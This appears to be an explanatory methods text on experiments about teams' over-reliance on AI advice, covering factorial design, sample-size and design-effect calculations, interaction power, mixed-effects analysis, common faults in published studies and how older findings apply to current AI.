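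In teams with concentrated expertise, one member takes all three relevant lessons, while the others spend 30 minutes on unrelated subjects. In teams with spread expertise, each member takes one relevant lesson and two unrelated ones. Both kinds of team have the same total knowledge, and everyone trains for the same time.

As in the earlier design for a hiring panel, the researcher uses private instruction sheets to give one member of each team the final decision and another the job of checking the AI, but tells only half the teams who has which duty. The researcher assigns these duties at random, regardless of who took which lessons.

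Crossing the two factors gives four conditions, which is known as a factorial design.

| | Roles stated | Roles unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise concentrated | 42 teams | 42 teams |
| Expertise spread | 42 teams | 42 teams |

The AI gives each team wrong advice on four of the 12 invoices. The researcher divides the invoices into three similar sets of four and gives a third of the teams wrong advice on each set, so that the effect of wrong advice isn't confused with the difficulty of particular invoices. Each set has one invoice for each lesson and one that needs only careful reading. A language model can write an argument for both answers to every invoice, so that the wrong recommendations are as fluent as the right ones.

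The researcher assigns a team to a condition only after three people have joined and finished a practice case, so teams that never form cannot distort the comparison. Four conditions and three sets of errors make 12 combinations. The researcher assigns teams in 14 blocks of 12, for a total of 168 teams, and uses each combination once per block to keep the conditions balanced throughout.

For each invoice, members answer privately, agree on a provisional answer, see the AI's recommendation and make a final decision. They get no feedback until the end.

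Two checks show whether the manipulations worked. First, members take a short individual test after the lessons, without the AI. The results should show that members learned what they were taught and that both kinds of team have the same total knowledge. Performance with the AI is a poor substitute for this test, because Gor and colleagues found that the trivia teams best at answering questions were not the best at using AI. Second, before the first invoice, members privately answer who is checking the AI. Most members of teams with stated roles should name the right person, and few members of the other teams should. The researcher should still analyse teams that fail these checks, since removing them would undo the random assignment.

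The main measure is over-reliance, here the share of the four wrong recommendations that a team follows. Under-reliance, the share of the eight correct recommendations that it rejects, helps show whether a team became better at judging the advice or just rejected more of it. The main comparison is between stated and unstated roles, and it is named in advance to limit the risk of a false positive. The second comparison is between concentrated and spread expertise.

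### How many teams

The sample depends on the smallest difference the researcher wants to detect. Chiang and colleagues found over-reliance of 68% in groups and 53% in individuals. They were not comparing roles, but a gap of 15 percentage points is large enough to matter in practice. For independent decisions, the number needed in each condition is:

**n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

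Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With rates of 68% and 53%, n is 166.

Four decisions by one team are not independent, because a team that follows one wrong recommendation is more likely to follow the next. The within-team correlation measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than decisions by different teams) to 1 (always the same). *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

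**Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation**

With m = 4 decisions per team and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.9. The study therefore needs 166 × 1.9 ≈ 315 decisions in each condition, which is 79 teams (237 people). Comparing two conditions takes 158 teams (474 people). The factorial design needs no more than this for its main comparison, because half of its teams have stated roles and half do not. It has 168 teams, so ten can drop out.

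The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most correlations among students taught together are between 0 and 0.2, but repeated decisions by the same three people could easily be more strongly correlated. A pilot study would help estimate the correlation, which considerably affects the sample size needed.

| Within-team correlation | Teams per condition | People in both conditions |
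|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 252 |
| 0.1 | 54 | 324 |
| 0.3 | 79 | 474 |
| 0.5 | 104 | 624 |
| 1 | 166 | 996 |

Giving each team more wrong recommendations only modestly reduces the number of teams needed. With eight instead of four and a correlation of 0.3, the study would still need 65 teams per condition. Detecting a smaller effect, such as 63% against 53%, would take 181 teams per condition, or 1,086 people altogether.

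The formula is an approximation. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* recommends estimating power by simulation when samples are small or when the outcome is a yes-or-no event that is either rare or common. A simulation can also include differences between the invoices, which the formula leaves out.

### Why an interaction needs four times as many

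An interaction means the effect of one factor depends on the other. For example, stating roles might reduce over-reliance by 15 points more in teams with spread expertise than in teams with concentrated expertise.

To estimate the main effect of roles, the researcher averages two conditions and subtracts the average of the other two. To estimate the interaction, she subtracts one difference from another, without averaging. If the random error in each condition's result has a variance of v, then:

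**Variance of the main effect = (v + v + v + v) ÷ 4 = v**

**Variance of the interaction = v + v + v + v = 4v**

The interaction's standard error is the square root of its variance, so it is twice as large as the main effect's. Halving it requires four times as many teams, so detecting an interaction of 15 points requires 632 teams, or 1,896 people. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) adds that interactions are often about half as large as main effects, which multiplies the required sample by four again.

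The statistics blog Data Colada reaches a similar conclusion. If a simple two-condition study needs 100 people, a factorial study needs at least 400 to show that a second factor eliminates the effect, and 800 to show that it reduces the effect by 70%.

With 168 teams, the invoice experiment has 80% power only for interactions of about 29 points or more. The researcher should therefore report the interaction as exploratory, with its confidence interval, and should not conclude from a non-significant result that the two factors work independently.

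### Analysing the results

The simplest valid analysis scores each team by the share of its four wrong AI recommendations that it followed, then compares the average scores across conditions. The team is the unit of analysis because the researcher assigned teams, not individuals, to conditions.

A mixed-effects logistic regression uses the individual decisions while still allowing for repetition:

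**Log-odds of following = b₀ + b₁(roles) + b₂(expertise) + b₃(roles × expertise) + team + case**

The team term allows for some teams being generally more inclined to follow the AI, and the case term allows for some errors being harder to spot. Coding each factor as −½ and +½ makes b₁ the effect of roles averaged over both expertise conditions. A second model of the same form covers the correct recommendations.

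The results should also appear in percentage points. If stating roles cuts over-reliance from 90% to 80% in one kind of team and from 60% to 45% in another, the second fall is larger in percentage points (15 against 10) but smaller in log-odds (0.61 against 0.81). Data Colada's *Interactions in Logit Regressions* (2017) warns that even the sign of the interaction can differ between the two scales.

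Counting each team member as a separate observation makes the result look far more certain than it is. In this example, the 79 teams with unstated roles follow 64% of wrong recommendations and the 79 with stated roles follow 56%. Every member records the team's final answer, so the data file has three identical rows for each decision.

| What the analysis counts as independent | Observations per condition | 95% confidence interval for the 8-point difference | p-value |
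|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 79 | −2 to 18 points | 0.14 |
| Decisions | 316 | 0.4 to 15.6 points | 0.04 |
| Members' answers | 948 | 3.6 to 12.4 points | 0.0004 |

The extra rows contain no new information. If stating roles had no effect, treating decisions as independent would still produce a significant result about 16% of the time, and treating members' answers as independent would do so about 41% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

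The same issue arises when individuals do several tasks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short programs with an AI coding agent. They caught about half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The p-value was 0.023 when the researchers counted each task separately and 0.046 when they accounted for each person having done several, and they rightly gave priority to the second figure. Even that is weak evidence that vigilance fades after a failure, because the 11 tasks came from only six people, and people who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round caught 39% of the hidden defects.

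### Faults to look for in a published study

| Fault | Signs |
|---|---|
| Team size changes with expertise | Teams with an expert have an extra member, or size depended on who was available |
| No initial judgment | The paper reports only how often final answers matched the AI's, with no comparison group working without it |
| Dropout that changes the groups | Conditions end with different numbers, or people switched condition when teammates left |
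| Exploratory results presented as tests | The subgroup, cut-off or outcome is missing from the preregistration |
| Trust ratings used as deference | A conclusion about what people did rests on a questionnaire |
| Members or decisions counted as independent | The degrees of freedom exceed the number of teams |

The last sign is easy to check from the degrees of freedom, which appear in brackets after a test statistic. A comparison of 158 teams should have about 156. If the paper reports t(472), the analysis probably counted 474 people instead of teams.

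Field studies are especially prone to the first fault. *Better Together?* (2025), an experiment with an algorithm for child-protection teams, used day-to-day variation in team size to explore whether larger teams benefited more. It found larger gains in equity but no detectable gain in efficiency. Days with more staff may also have differed in workload or in which staff were present, so the paper rightly calls this early evidence.

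Chen and colleagues found 66% over-reliance among tutors, but tutors made 52% of the same errors unaided. Without a record of tutors' initial judgments or an unaided comparison, a reader might attribute the whole 66% to the AI.

Dropout can make stating roles appear to reduce deference when it has no effect. If teams in both conditions would follow 65% of wrong recommendations on average, the two results should match. But if ten of the 79 teams with stated roles find the task tedious and leave, and those ten would have followed 95%, the remaining 69 will average 61%. The paper should report how many teams left each condition and when, and whether its conclusion holds if the missing teams are assumed to have followed a high share of wrong recommendations.

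Exploratory claims often rest on comparing a significant result with a non-significant one. In the invoice experiment, stating roles might reduce over-reliance by 16 points in teams with spread expertise (p = 0.03) and by 9 points in the others (p = 0.2). It would be wrong to conclude that stating roles helps only when expertise is spread, because the 7-point difference between the two effects has a p-value of about 0.5. Data Colada lists this mistake among the reasons so many small studies appear to find interactions.

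Attitudes and behaviour can also diverge. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They agreed much less with the errors than with the correct ratings, yet revised their own ratings almost equally often after both (21% and 17%). Measuring only agreement would have been misleading about how the AI affected the experts' ratings.

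A study with any of these faults can still be useful. Before dismissing it, a reader can ask in which direction the fault would bias the result and whether that bias could be large enough to explain the result.

### Applying older experiments to current AI

Much of the evidence on deference comes from systems that few organisations would choose in late 2026. According to *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), predicting reoffending was the most common task in the experiments it surveyed. COMPAS, a tool for this task, was only modestly accurate, gave no reasons and could not answer questions. GPT-3.5 could give reasons and answer questions, but did both poorly. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is unclear how far findings about conventional tools extend to generative AI, which takes open-ended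 requests and produces whole documents or programs.

When researchers script an AI's errors, the resulting accuracy rates are a poor guide to how readers would do with a working product, because the researchers choose both how often the AI fails and how plausible its errors are. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. After ten correct suggestions, 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12 cases, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The smaller fall among the most experienced is still good evidence that experience gave some protection.

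The invoice experiment has the same limitation. Its AI is right on 8 of 12 cases, or about 67%. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research indicating that an aid may be worse than none when its reliability falls below 70–75%.

Differences between conditions are more likely than percentages to carry over to current models, provided that their cause doesn't depend on how good the AI is. Three people who must agree will still sometimes want a tiebreaker, and two people who share the job of checking may still each leave it to the other. But a current model can explain its answer, respond to objections and often point to the evidence, so a member who disagrees with it will find it much harder to argue against than COMPAS. This could increase deference to wrong answers and also make correct ones easier to verify.

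A result that carries over exactly to a new setting may still lead to a different decision there. If stating roles reduces over-reliance by 15 points, teams using the AI in the invoice experiment gain 5 points of accuracy, and under-reliance would have to rise by 7.5 points to cancel that gain. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same reduction adds 0.75 points of accuracy, and a 0.8-point rise in under-reliance cancels it.

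High over-reliance can also do less harm than it seems to if the AI is rarely wrong. A team that follows 60% of the errors of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time accepts 20 wrong recommendations in every 100. If it follows 90% of the errors of an AI that is right 98% of the time, it accepts fewer than two. Whether those errors are tolerable depends on how serious they are.

### Checking an AI that is rarely wrong

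People seem to put in less effort as an AI improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to assess 44 CVs, and those with a higher-quality AI put in less effort and were less accurate. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that people checking facts tried less hard when the AI was confident. The fact-checkers still gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgment.

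People can reduce their effort and still underuse a good AI. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) found that people used a diagnostic aid less efficiently as it became more useful. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 people an AI tool that failed on one, three or five of ten diagrams, then let them bid to use it on tasks that paid 50 cents for success. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. If the tool had kept failing at the same rates, using it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so people undervalued the most reliable version most.

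Records from real work are harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments became 22% less frequent between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, partly because comments declined along with rejections. But better code would also need fewer comments, and they had no measure of code quality.

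Whether people catch a rare error depends heavily on how easily they can check the AI's output. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, law students used an assistant that was 87% to 98% accurate, depending on the legal requirement. It linked every recommendation to a passage or table in the case file, and the students caught most of its errors while working about a quarter faster than students without it. However, the students had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's own staff spend about four.

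Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers had no such help with the hidden defects, which passed the automatic checks. They fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier programs had done. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. People may therefore check AI output and still miss errors, which is a reason for caution about surveys such as *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), in which many of 1,503 Americans said that they check. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, 2026) similarly reports that current models' remaining mistakes tend to look convincing.

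These studies tested or observed individual judgments, so they don't show whether a group would do better. Research on rare targets suggests that a majority vote may not help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed 51.1% of targets when only 10% of cases contained one, and pooling their judgments made this worse. If AI errors are equally easy to miss, a majority of three independent checkers would miss about 52% of them. Reopening a case whenever at least one checker objects would reduce the misses to about 13%, but would cause more false alarms.

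Testing this with realistic error rates requires long sessions or many teams. An AI that is right 95% of the time makes four errors in 80 cases. At five minutes per case, a team would need nearly seven hours to finish them. A researcher could instead give each team 20 cases with a single error near the end. Each team would then provide only one observation of over-reliance, so detecting the same 15-point difference would take 332 teams, or 996 people.
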